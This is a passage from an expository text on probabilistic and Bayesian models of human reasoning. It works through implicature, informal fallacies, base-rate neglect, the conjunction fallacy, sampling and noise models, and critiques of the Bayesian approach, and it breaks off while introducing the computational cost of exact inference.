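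"Some" usually carries an implicature too. "Some of the students passed" is literally true if all of them passed, but a helpful speaker who knew that would have said "all", so we hear "some but not all". Someone who reads "some" this way in a syllogism will refuse to infer "some chemists are beekeepers" from "all chemists are beekeepers", and will infer "some chemists are not beekeepers" from "some chemists are beekeepers". Logicians count both as mistakes. Young children draw this implicature less often than adults do, so they can appear more logical than adults by this standard.

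In 1971 the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky called the step from "if" to "only if" an "invited inference". Suppose a parent tells a child, "if you mow the lawn, I'll pay you five dollars". The child hears "only if" partly for the same reason that people hear "some" as "not all". A parent who meant to pay anyway could have just said "I'll pay you five dollars". But this rules out only the possibility that the parent will pay no matter what. The parent might also pay for washing the car, so to reach "only if you mow", the child must assume that the parent has mentioned every way to earn the money.

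### A listener who uses Bayes' theorem

In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's idea into a calculation, the Rational Speech Act model. The listener imagines what a speaker would have said in each possible situation, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer how likely each situation is from what the speaker did say. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) illustrates this with three faces: one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with glasses and a hat. If the speaker says "glasses", the listener should pick the face with glasses and a moustache, because a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have identified it by saying "hat".

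Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, applied the model to "some" and "all". In one of their stories, Laura has received three letters and says that some of them contain cheques. Suppose she has opened all three, and that we thought zero, one, two and three cheques equally likely before she spoke.

1. A listener who takes words literally would give three cheques a probability of 1 on hearing "all". On hearing "some", this listener would give one, two and three cheques a probability of 1/3 each.
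2. Laura prefers words that would make a literal listener confident of the truth. In the simplest version of the model, she chooses each word in proportion to that confidence. If there are three cheques, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 1/3, so she says "all" with probability 3/4 and "some" with probability 1/4. If there are one or two, only "some" is true, so she is certain to say it.
3. We hear "some". The likelihoods for one, two and three cheques are 1, 1 and 1/4. Scaled to add up to 1, they become 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

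The probability of three cheques is therefore 0.11, down from 0.33 on the literal reading. The full model has a parameter for how consistently speakers choose the best word. With Goodman and Stuhlmüller's best estimate of this parameter, 3.4, the probability would fall to about 0.01.

If Laura has opened only one of the three letters, she can't be sure that "all" is true, so she says "some" if that letter contains a cheque. The probability that it does is 1/3 if there is one cheque, 2/3 if there are two and 1 if there are three, so her remark is now evidence *for* three cheques.

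| Letters Laura has opened | One cheque | Two cheques | Three cheques |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this on 50 people, who divided $100 between the four possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had opened every letter, people bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had opened only one or two, this difference disappeared. In a second experiment, Laura used number words instead. When she had opened two letters and said that one had a cheque, people bet less on three cheques than on one, but not reliably less on two than on one. This is reasonable, because the unopened letter might contain a second cheque. A theory in which a fixed rule of grammar turns "some" into "some but not all" would have to be extended to explain why the speaker's knowledge matters.

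The main analysis of the first experiment left out 45 of the 150 answers because those participants had not clearly accepted what the story implied about Laura's knowledge. When the story said that she had looked at two letters, people still bet an average of $35 that she knew the exact number of cheques. Goodman and Stuhlmüller also ran an analysis that included all the answers and built each person's view of Laura's knowledge into the model. In that analysis, the model's predictions for the two experiments correlated at 0.95 with the average bets.

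That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had tuned the model to the same bets, as Skoczeń and Smywiński-Pohl object. The philosopher Schwarz, in *RSA models of scalar implicature*, calls the usual way of setting the consistency parameter "terribly dodgy" because it assumes that we can already measure how much speakers care about being understood. The effect of Laura's knowledge is better evidence, because Goodman and Stuhlmüller predicted its direction from the theory. Skoczeń and Smywiński-Pohl also ran the number-word experiment twice in Polish. The first attempt gave different results, but its participants had started with different expectations about the cheques, and the model predicted their answers once it included those expectations. The second matched the original results.

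A harder problem is that the researcher decides what Laura could have said. If we also let her say "some but not all", she says plain "some" only 40 per cent of the time when there are one or two cheques. The probability of three cheques after "some" then rises from 0.11 to 0.24, so most of the implicature disappears. We can restore it by adding a penalty for longer phrases, which is plausible, but then we have to choose the size of the penalty.

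What a sentence implies also depends on the question under discussion. In an example Schwarz adapts from the linguist Robyn Carston, "we have apple juice" suggests there is no orange juice if someone asked which juices there are, but not if they asked only about apple juice. *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2015) argues that the basic model cannot account for certain implicatures. For example, "some or all of the letters" has the same literal meaning as "some of the letters", but suggests that the speaker doesn't know whether it is all of them.

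### No side effects were found, so the drug is safe

Listeners also have to judge whether an argument is any good. Textbooks warn against informal fallacies, which are supposed to be flawed in something other than their logical form. One is the argument from ignorance, as in "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". But doctors routinely rely on arguments from a lack of evidence, such as "this drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects".

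Kevin Korb, in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy*, analysed a range of traditional fallacies and found more merit in them than people usually admit. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, treat fallacies as types of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. For the drug, the strength depends on three numbers:

- the prior probability that the drug is harmful
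- the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that it finds side effects if the drug is harmful
- the test's selectivity, which is the chance that it finds none if the drug is safe

Bayes' theorem combines them:

P(safe|none found) = selectivity × P(safe) / [selectivity × P(safe) + (1 − sensitivity) × P(harmful)]

Suppose a harmful drug injures one patient in a thousand. A trial with 50 patients has about a 5 per cent chance of including an injured patient, and a trial with 2,300 has a 90 per cent chance. Suppose also that each trial has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, in which a patient falls ill for another reason and the researchers blame the drug. Both trials then have a selectivity of 0.95, but the sensitivity is about 0.1 for the small trial and 0.9 for the large one.

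| Belief that the drug is safe, beforehand | After a clean trial of 50 | After a clean trial of 2,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The small trial is almost worthless as evidence, because it would probably have found nothing either way. Someone who already gave its conclusion a probability of 0.90 will still agree with it, so we need to separate how convinced a person ends up from how much the argument changed their belief. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, use this distinction to explain why "God exists, because God exists" is a bad argument even though it is valid, since it cannot change anyone's mind.

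Finding side effects is usually stronger evidence than finding none. A side effect in the large trial would raise the belief that the drug is harmful from 0.50 to 0.95, while a clean result would raise the belief that it is safe from 0.50 to 0.90. With an even prior, a positive result is the stronger evidence whenever the test is better than chance and its selectivity is higher than its sensitivity.

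The argument about ghosts is weak because we have no test likely to settle the matter, and because most of us start out doubting that ghosts exist. Oddly, it also uses the lack of a *denial* to support a positive claim. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, show that even this can be reasonable. Suppose you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and hear that Smith hasn't said no. If nobody has replied yet, you learn nothing from this, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. If you started out 0.5 sure that Smith was coming, and there was a 0.9 probability that Smith would have said no if not coming, you should now be 0.91 sure.

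Some philosophers say that a person who argues for ghosts by asking others to disprove their existence unfairly shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues answer that this only labels the argument as weak. If a lack of evidence can be a good reason, we still need to know why it is a bad one here.

In their first experiment testing the account, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced one of the speakers should be.

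| What varied | Stronger version | Rating | Weaker version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | reliable, such as a research body | 5.58 | unreliable, such as a street interview | 3.21 |
| Type of argument | positive | 4.53 | negative | 4.27 |
| The speaker's earlier belief | "fairly convinced" | 4.47 | "sort of believed" | 4.32 |

All three differences were in the predicted direction and statistically reliable, but two were tiny. In a second experiment, people found positive evidence more convincing than either kind of negative evidence. They did not always reject arguments structured like the one about ghosts. When the question was whether a book was on a library shelf, they rated that kind of argument at 6.2, compared with 4.0 for ordinary negative evidence. These ratings show that people respond to the right factors, but nobody measured the participants' probabilities, so we can't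 tell from them whether people combine those factors in the right proportions.

### Because an expert said so

Logic does not consider who is speaking, so an appeal to authority looks like a fallacy. A Bayesian account can treat the source like a test that may be faulty. Suppose a doctor tells you that a drug is safe. You think there is a 0.6 chance that the doctor is reliable, meaning always right, and a 0.4 chance that the doctor is guessing and would say "safe" half the time. The probability of hearing "safe" is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the drug is safe, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is not. If you first gave the drug a 0.5 chance of being safe, you should raise that to 0.8. If unreliable doctors always say "safe", perhaps because the manufacturer pays them, the two probabilities become 1 and 0.4, and you should raise your belief only to 0.71.

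A doubtful source also limits how convincing any message can be. If a guesser would be just as ready to invent fifty studies as one, hearing about fifty will not raise your confidence above 0.8. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) therefore predicted that the effects of evidence quality and source reliability would multiply rather than add. They gave 97 sixth-form students arguments such as that a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The source was either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Both factors mattered, and strong evidence from a reliable source was especially convincing, as predicted.

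In their second experiment, 120 students rated their belief in an energy drink before and after reading a message about it. The source made a clear difference when the message consisted of athletes' endorsements, but no reliable difference when it gave scientific results or merely praised the bubbles. Hahn and colleagues point out that this fits Bayes' theorem, because a better source can add more or less belief depending on how convincing the message already is. But because the theorem allows such varied results, the second experiment is a weaker test than the first. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, later treated expertise and trustworthiness as separate parts of a Bayesian network, and found people's ratings broadly consistent with it in two experiments.

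### Which context matters?

We might still object that the hard part comes before the calculation. Suppose the drug's manufacturer hides every trial that finds side effects. Outsiders will then hear of no side effects whether or not the drug is safe, so the lack of reports is no evidence, and a belief of 0.50 that the drug is safe should stay at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.90. Bayes' theorem gives the right answer once we include this possibility, but we have to think of it ourselves. We could also ask whether the trial lasted long enough or included pregnant women, and there is no obvious end to such questions. *Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument* makes the general point that to understand natural arguments we need knowledge and insight that formal rules do not contain.

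Discussing how to choose priors, Hahn and Oaksford reply that every formal model has to be matched to a real problem somehow, and that a formalism is not usually expected to specify how. They add that probability at least offers an account of relevance, in which one fact is irrelevant to another if learning the first would not change the probability of the second.

This is a good answer to anyone who prefers logic, since logic also needs somebody to supply the missing premises. It is less satisfying as an account of how people reason, because to use their test of relevance we must already have thought of the fact and know how it affects the probabilities. Oaksford accepts that the plausibility of even "Tweety flies" depends on everything else we believe. The experiments on fallacies avoid this difficulty because participants did not have to think of asking who had supplied the evidence or,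 in some cases, how many studies there were. They learned these facts from the dialogues and only had to weigh them.

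## How well people follow Bayes' theorem, 1974 to today

Most of the experiments on fallacies did not measure all the probabilities in Bayes' theorem, so they could not show how closely people follow it. This is easier to check when a problem states the prior and the likelihoods, because it then has only one right answer. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reviewed their early experiments in the journal *Science*. People's answers in these experiments were often far from the right one.

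### Neglected base rates

In one experiment, people read short descriptions of men and judged how likely each was to be an engineer. One group was told that the men came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other that they came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For any description, the odds that the man is an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the first group (7/3 divided by 3/7). If the second group gives a probability of 0.5, for example, the first should give 0.84. The two groups gave almost the same answers. They used the proportions when they had no description, but answered 0.5 when they read one with no information about either job.

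Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, because the prior in such problems is the base rate, meaning how common something is. The best-known example is about breast cancer screening. *Effects of visualizing statistical information* gives a standard version. One per cent of the women screened have cancer. The chance of a positive result is 80 per cent for a woman with cancer and 9.6 per cent for a woman without it. The task is to work out the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

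1. The probability of cancer and a positive result is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.
2. The probability of no cancer and a positive result is 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.095.
3. The probability of a positive result is therefore 0.103.
4. The probability of cancer given a positive result is 0.008 / 0.103, or about 7.8 per cent.

Most people, including doctors, expect a much higher figure. Someone who answers 80 per cent has stated the probability of a positive result given cancer instead of the probability of cancer given a positive result. A positive result is about eight times as likely with cancer as without it, but the disease is so rare that most positive results still come from healthy women.

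People also tend to ask how well the evidence fits their own hypothesis but not how well it fits the alternative. Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and William Dragan tested this in 1993 with a problem in which you have to work out whether your sister's car is model X or model Y. You remember that it does more than 25 miles to the gallon and has had no serious mechanical trouble, and you know that 65 per cent of Xs do more than 25 miles to the gallon. You may ask for one more fact. Most participants asked how many Xs are free of mechanical trouble.

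The useful fact is the percentage of Ys that do more than 25 miles to the gallon. If the two models are equally common, and 65 per cent of Xs and 20 per cent of Ys do, the probability that the car is an X is 0.65 / 0.85, or 0.76. If 90 per cent of Ys do, the probability is only 0.42. Two facts about X leave both likelihood ratios unknown, so we can't use them to work out which model the car is, however favourable they are to X.

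### Linda the bank teller

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a person cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* reports that 85 per cent of respondents ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable. When people rated the statements on a scale from 1 to 9, 82 per cent made the same mistake, and the average ratings were 3.5 for "bank teller" and 5.6 for "feminist bank teller". This mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, violates coherence, and the betting argument would apply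 to anyone who bet money on such beliefs.

The conjunction fallacy became less common but rarely disappeared when experiments ruled out reading "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". That reading is an implicature, like the one from "some" to "not all", and people who adopt it make no mistake when they judge "bank teller and feminist" more likely. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) review these experiments in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*. One way to rule out the reading was to ask about bank tellers who are not feminists as well.

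Tversky and Kahneman gave another example that the defence does not fit at all. People estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "-ing", and how many have "n" as their sixth letter. They gave higher estimates for "-ing" because those words are easier to think of, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

Huang and colleagues collected one of the largest sets of such judgements just before the 2020 American presidential election. They analysed the answers of 1,162 people, who each made 78 judgements about whether Biden or Trump would win particular states. In 59 per cent of cases, people rated a conjunction such as "Biden wins Ohio and Michigan" as more likely than at least one of its parts. In 53 per cent of cases, they mistakenly rated "A or B" as less likely than A or less likely than B. People who did better on a three-question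 test of reflective thinking made both mistakes less often, but the mistakes were far too common to be explained by a few careless participants.

### Predicting films and life spans

Tom Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum came to a much more favourable conclusion in 2006. They asked people to make predictions about familiar things, without giving them any probabilities. For example, people predicted how long an 18-year-old man would live, and how much a film would take in total if it had taken $10 million so far and they didn't know how long it had been showing.

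We can work out the best answer for the film with Bayes' theorem.

1. Call the total T, in millions of dollars. You are equally likely to hear about the film at any point in its takings, so the likelihood of hearing about it at $10 million is proportional to 1/T. It is zero if T is below 10.
2. The prior is how common each total is. Most films take little and a few take a fortune, and a curve proportional to 1/T^1.5 has roughly this shape.
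3. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to 1/T^2.5, for totals above 10.
4. Under this curve, the probability that the total exceeds some amount x is (10/x)^1.5. This is one half when x is about 15.9.

So the total is as likely to be above $15.9 million as below it, which makes $15.9 million a sensible prediction. With this prior, the prediction is always 1.59 times the takings so far. Under the same rule, the predicted age of death for the 18-year-old would be 29. Life spans need a different prior because they cluster around 75, so the best prediction for an 18-year-old is close to the average. For a man of 96, it is a few years more than 96.

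Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from real records of films, lifespans, poems, terms in Congress and other things. People's median answers were mostly close to the best possible predictions, and people changed how they predicted to suit the subject, as they should. They did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, which they overestimated.

These results show that people know something about the shapes of quite different distributions and apply it without being told to. They are weaker evidence about what any one person knows. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei pointed out in 2008 that a crowd's median could be close to the best answer even if each member remembered only a couple of films or deaths.

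### Counting women instead of multiplying percentages

People do better on the screening problem when it is about numbers of women. Imagine 10,000 of them:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| All | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women with a positive result, 80 have cancer, which is 7.8 per cent as before. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* includes a version of the problem in this form, known as natural frequencies. People no longer have to account for the base rate separately, because the numbers of positive results with cancer (80) and without it (950) already reflect how rare the disease is. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, who introduced the method in 1995, wrote that "neglect of base rates is perfectly rational in natural sampling".

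In their experiments, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, 48 per cent of answers were correct with frequencies and 22 per cent with probabilities. Later studies found lower rates. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which the averages were 24 per cent with frequencies and 4 per cent with probabilities. The improvement from using frequencies is large and well replicated, but about three quarters of people still get the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many of them turn the frequencies back into probabilities, which makes the calculation harder.

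Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought that frequencies help because the human mind evolved to deal with counts of real events. They compared the mind to a calculator that can do arithmetic with Arabic numerals but not Roman ones. Others think that frequencies help because they make it easier to see that the 80 women are part of the 1,030. If so, a good diagram of the percentages should help too. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an early summary of the meta-analysis, reports that the advantage of frequencies shrinks when both versions come with a diagram, which favours the second explanation. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, a study of 342 students, Chapman and Liu (2009) found that frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the mind evolved to use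 them.

### Sound beliefs and a noisy memory

People therefore predict film takings well but rank statements about Linda badly. Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda result by representativeness, meaning that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. This explanation seems right for Linda, but we can't use it to predict how often people will make the same mistake about the weather or an election.

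Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people's beliefs follow probability theory and that errors come from reading them out. To judge how likely rain is, you recall some days and count the rainy ones, but with a small probability d you misread a day, counting a dry one as rainy or a rainy one as dry. If the true proportion of rainy days is P, the proportion you count is, on average,

(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

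If d, the chance of misreading a case, is 0.1, an event with a probability of 0.05 gets an average estimate of 0.14, and one with a probability of 0.95 gets 0.86. Estimates for rare events rise because more non-events are misread as events than the reverse, and estimates for common events fall for the opposite reason. People also avoid extreme estimates, a pattern psychologists call conservatism.

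*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the conjunction fallacy by random variation. Someone who recalls one set of cases for "bank teller" and another for "feminist bank teller" will get two estimates that vary by chance, and the estimate for "feminist bank teller" will sometimes be higher. This happens most easily when the true probabilities are close, as they are for Linda, because if she is a bank teller, she is very probably a feminist one.

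The noise model makes a more surprising prediction about sums of judgements. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. Noise adds an extra d to each term, but two terms are added and two subtracted, so the extra d's cancel and the average should still be zero. P(A and B) + P(A and not-B) − P(A) should be zero too in probability theory, but two terms are added and only one is subtracted, so the model predicts an average of d. In experiments on the weather, people's average judgements were coherent in the first combination but not in the second, as the model predicts. This is better evidence for the model than any number of conjunction fallacies, because a person relying on resemblance would have no reason to be coherent in just these cases.

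### A few samples, corrected by a prior

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) explain the same effects without assuming a faulty memory. They start with someone at a village fair who wonders how likely they are to knock down a coconut. The person imagines one throw, and the coconut falls. The proportion of successes gives a probability of 1, which is absurd after a single imagined throw. Imagining more throws would help, but the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes over 25,000 samples to be practically certain of a probability to within 0.02.

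A sensible person would therefore combine the few samples with a prior belief about what probabilities are usually like. In the simplest case, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Bayes' theorem then has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, so one success in one throw gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 2/3. More generally, with k successes in N samples, the estimate is

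(k + β) / (N + 2β)

where β measures how strongly the prior favours the middle. To see what β might be in practice, Zhu and colleagues looked at how often people in a large collection of British English use phrases such as "fair chance" and "doubtful", and what probabilities those phrases stand for. The answer was about 0.27. With that value, one success in one throw gives 0.82.

A few samples, corrected in this way, produce conjunction errors. For example, suppose A has a true probability of 0.10, "A and B" has a true probability of 0.08, and β is 1.

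1. The person draws ten samples for A. They contain one A on average, so the average estimate is (1 + 1) / 12, or 0.17. This is already closer to the middle than 0.10.
2. If the person draws ten new samples for "A and B", the average estimate is (0.8 + 1) / 12, or 0.15. The order is right on average, but by chance the conjunction comes out higher about 28 per cent of the time.
3. Checking two things in each sample takes longer, so the person may draw only four samples for "A and B". The average estimate is then (0.32 + 1) / 6, or 0.22.
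4. The conjunction now has the higher average, and it comes out higher about 52 per cent of the time.

With fewer samples, the prior counts for more and the estimate moves further towards the middle. A person who adjusts their estimates this way will be less coherent than one who reports the raw proportions, but their estimates will be closer to the truth on average, as long as the prior is about right.

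Step 3 is the weak point. If people used the same samples for both judgements, they could never rate the conjunction as more likely than the single event, and Huang and colleagues say it would be wasteful to throw away one set of samples and draw another. In support of Zhu and colleagues, people's estimates do vary more for conjunctions than for single events, as one would expect from smaller samples. The noise model needs a similar assumption, that people misread conjunctions more often.

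### Telling the two models apart

If d equals β / (N + 2β), the two models predict the same average judgements for single events and for statements with "and" or "or". Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as how likely it is to be icy on a frosty day. In the noise model, a person recalls days of all kinds, sometimes misreading whether they were frosty or icy, and divides the number that seemed both by the number that seemed frosty. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only frosty days and judges "icy" as they would any single event.

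The difference shows up in another combination of judgements:

P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not-B) × P(not-B) − P(A)

Probability theory and the noise model both predict that this quantity is zero. The noise model does so because the misread days still form one consistent set. In the Bayesian sampler, the quantity should be above zero for two rare events that usually go together, and below zero for two common ones. For example, suppose that 10 per cent of days are icy, 10 per cent are frosty, and 80 per cent of frosty days are icy. If d, or its equivalent, is 0.1, the sampler predicts 0.05.

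Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about two rare kinds of weather in England, "icy" and "frosty", and two common kinds, "normal" and "typical". They tested four such combinations for each pair of words, and seven of the eight differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler best described the average judgements of 40 students, and the noise model best described those of 18.

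In their other experiment, 84 students judged less closely related events, such as "cold" and "rainy". The combinations were close to zero, as the noise model predicts, but the sampler's predictions were also too close to zero for this result to count against it. The sampler still fitted the average judgements of more students than the noise model did. When Zhu and colleagues looked at individual answers instead of averages, the sampler did better only if people were assumed to draw no more than about 17 samples. When larger samples were allowed, the noise model did as well as the sampler in the first experiment and better in the second. The sampler probably gives the better account of conditional probability, but these experiments do not settle whether the pull towards the middle comes from a prior or from noise.

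*Evaluating the Role of Mental Sampling in Probability Judgments* (Liu, Bröder and Singmann, 2025) tested the models' shared assumption that people judge probabilities by drawing mental samples. Participants in two online experiments ranked sets of four events (A, not-A, B and not-B) by likelihood. If rain is more likely than snow, then no snow must be more likely than no rain, and a ranking that breaks this rule is illogical. Someone who ranks by drawing samples will produce some illogical rankings more often than others, and the participants' rankings followed the predicted pattern. Adding noise doesn't change the predictions, so the study supports sampling without favouring either model.

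There are also errors that neither model explains well. People give a different probability to "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" than to "a lawyer", although the two mean the same thing. *Noise in Cognition*, an overview, suggests that a small sample depends on where the search for cases starts, and that the examples in a question set this starting point. This seems plausible, and would also explain the result for words ending in "-ing". But it is an addition to both models, since it concerns which samples come to mind, not how people turn them into a number.

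### Quantum probability

Some psychologists no longer assume that people's underlying beliefs are coherent in the ordinary sense. They use the mathematics of quantum theory, but don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. *Quantum Cognition*, a review article, recommends this mathematics for cases where answering one question changes a person's state of mind before they answer the next.

In these models, a state of mind is an arrow, each possible answer is a direction, and the probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that after reading about Linda, your state of mind is 30 degrees from "feminist" and 75 degrees from "bank teller". The probability of "bank teller" is then 0.07. If you consider "feminist" first, you accept it with probability 0.75, and your state of mind moves to that direction. From there, "bank teller" is only 45 degrees away,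 so its probability is 0.5. This represents the idea that it is easier to imagine Linda working in a bank once you think of her as a feminist. The probability of "feminist and then bank teller" is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, compared with 0.07 for "bank teller" alone.

In the simple quantum model, the conjunction can be rated above its less likely part but never above its more likely part, since the conjunction's 0.375 is a fraction of the likelier part's 0.75. In the election study, people often rated the conjunction above both parts. Huang and colleagues found this in 62 per cent of the conjunction fallacies. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found it in 37 per cent, using about half of the same participants. Both figures are too high for the simple quantum model.

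The election data contained a problem for the other models too. Nearly three quarters of the time, people's probabilities for Biden and for Trump winning the same state added up to more than 1. A pull towards the middle cannot produce this, because it raises the lower probability by as much as it reduces the higher one. (The Canadian students who judged current affairs erred the other way, giving an event and its negation a total of only 0.91.)

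Huang and colleagues therefore combined quantum probabilities with a process in which a person's answer drifts along the scale as evidence comes in. This drift can be biased towards higher numbers. They compared the models using a score that penalises extra adjustable parameters, with lower scores being better.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 718 |
| Bayesian sampler | 663 |
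| New model without the quantum part | 618 |
| New model with the quantum part | 617 |

The new model did much better than the Bayesian sampler, but almost all of the improvement came from letting answers drift. The quantum part helped a little more when the researchers fitted the models to some kinds of judgement and used them to predict the others. On Zhu and colleagues' data about the weather, the two models did about equally well. People's answers, at least about elections, therefore contain a bias that the sampler lacks, but there is little evidence here that explaining them requires quantum probabilities.

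### Solving the problem on paper

People's everyday predictions may fit probability theory even though most people fail the screening problem, because the two tasks require different abilities. To solve the written problem, people have to understand three percentages, see how they fit together and do the arithmetic, which they don't need to do to guess what a film will earn. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) treats solving such problems as a skill, like reading an X-ray. It shows that people can learn this skill with either percentages or frequencies, and that those who are good with numbers do better.

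A doctor who had followed up every woman screened at a hospital might likewise know that few positive results turn out to be cancer, and still be unable to do the calculation. But if the doctor had learned about the test at a specialist clinic where half the patients have cancer, that experience would be badly misleading in routine screening. Of every 1,000 women at the clinic, 400 would have cancer and a positive result, and 48 would have a positive result without cancer. The doctor would correctly remember that nearly nine in ten positive results there meant cancer, but in routine screening the figure is 7.8 per cent. The doctor could gather new experience slowly, putting patients at risk of misjudgements in the meantime, or could calculate the answer on paper from the test's accuracy at the clinic and the base rate in routine screening.

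## Objections to the Bayesian account and the replies, 1990 to today

Bayesian psychologists can explain why people predict a film's box-office takings well and why they rank the statements in the Linda problem badly. Some critics suspect that these psychologists could have explained the opposite results just as easily.

### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) gives the example of seeing someone on campus who looks like your friend John. You should be fairly confident it is John if he works there, and less confident if you have never seen him on campus. If he died twenty years ago, you should be sure it is somebody else.

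Suppose a person's appearance has a probability of 0.8 if the person is John and 0.1 if not. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior odds that the person is John by eight. For any final probability other than 0 or 1, we can find a prior that makes it correct.

| How sure the participant is that it is John | Prior that makes this answer correct |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 |

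A researcher who chooses the prior after seeing how people answer can call almost any answer optimal. Bowers and Davis argue that researchers often do this, and that they also adjust the likelihoods and the values they assign to different outcomes. They say that if the data had come out differently, someone would have built a different Bayesian model and still concluded that people are close to optimal.

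The problem goes away if we keep the prior fixed and ask for a second judgement. The participant who answered 0.50, for example, has an implied prior of 0.11. If this person starts from the same prior in a new case, and gets a blurred glimpse that is only twice as likely to come from John as from a stranger, the answer should be 0.20. A very different answer would count against the model.

Some Bayesian models are much more open than others to the objection that they can be adjusted to fit the data. Oaksford and Chater's repaired model of conditional inference has four adjustable numbers for four acceptance rates, so a good fit is little evidence for the model. Their model of the card task relies on an assumption about rarity that Wason's cards do not satisfy, but it did predict how people's choices would change when Kirby varied the probabilities. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their priors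 for films and life spans from public records, which left them little to adjust.

Bowers and Davis also complain that Bayesians seldom compare their models with simpler ones. Evolution tends to produce solutions that are good enough, and a good-enough method will often give nearly the same answers as the best one. For example, if a film has taken $10 million so far, someone who always adds half would predict a total of $15 million. The Bayesian prediction was $15.9 million, and few experiments could distinguish the two.

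Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition*, raise two related problems: task selection, in which researchers may report the tasks on which people do well, and model selection, in which they may pick whichever version of a model fits best. The choice of task matters because people look like excellent Bayesians in studies of films and life spans but poor ones in studies of breast cancer screening. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment*, compare the Bayesian approach to behaviourism, which also tried to explain behaviour without describing what happens inside the head.

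In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that nobody holds the extreme view that Jones and Love attack. They said Bayesians do study the mind's algorithms and representations and compare rival models. This is true of the work on mental sampling, but less true of the early models of logic puzzles.

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012), Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed what Bayesian models are for and had not tested the approach against a specific alternative. Griffiths and colleagues also defended explanations by purpose, in which a solution's optimality helps explain why people use it. Bowers and Davis responded that a Bayesian analysis must start by assuming that behaviour is near-optimal, and that researchers then treat a good fit as evidence for that assumption.

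No experiment can refute the Bayesian approach as a whole, a weakness it shares with Mary Henle's claim that people reason logically from premises of their own. But experiments can refute particular Bayesian models when researchers measure the priors separately or predict the direction of a change in advance, and several models have passed such tests.

### Could anyone do the calculation?

Even a model that fits perfectly might require an impossible amount of calculation. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of puzzles for which the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the puzzle's size.

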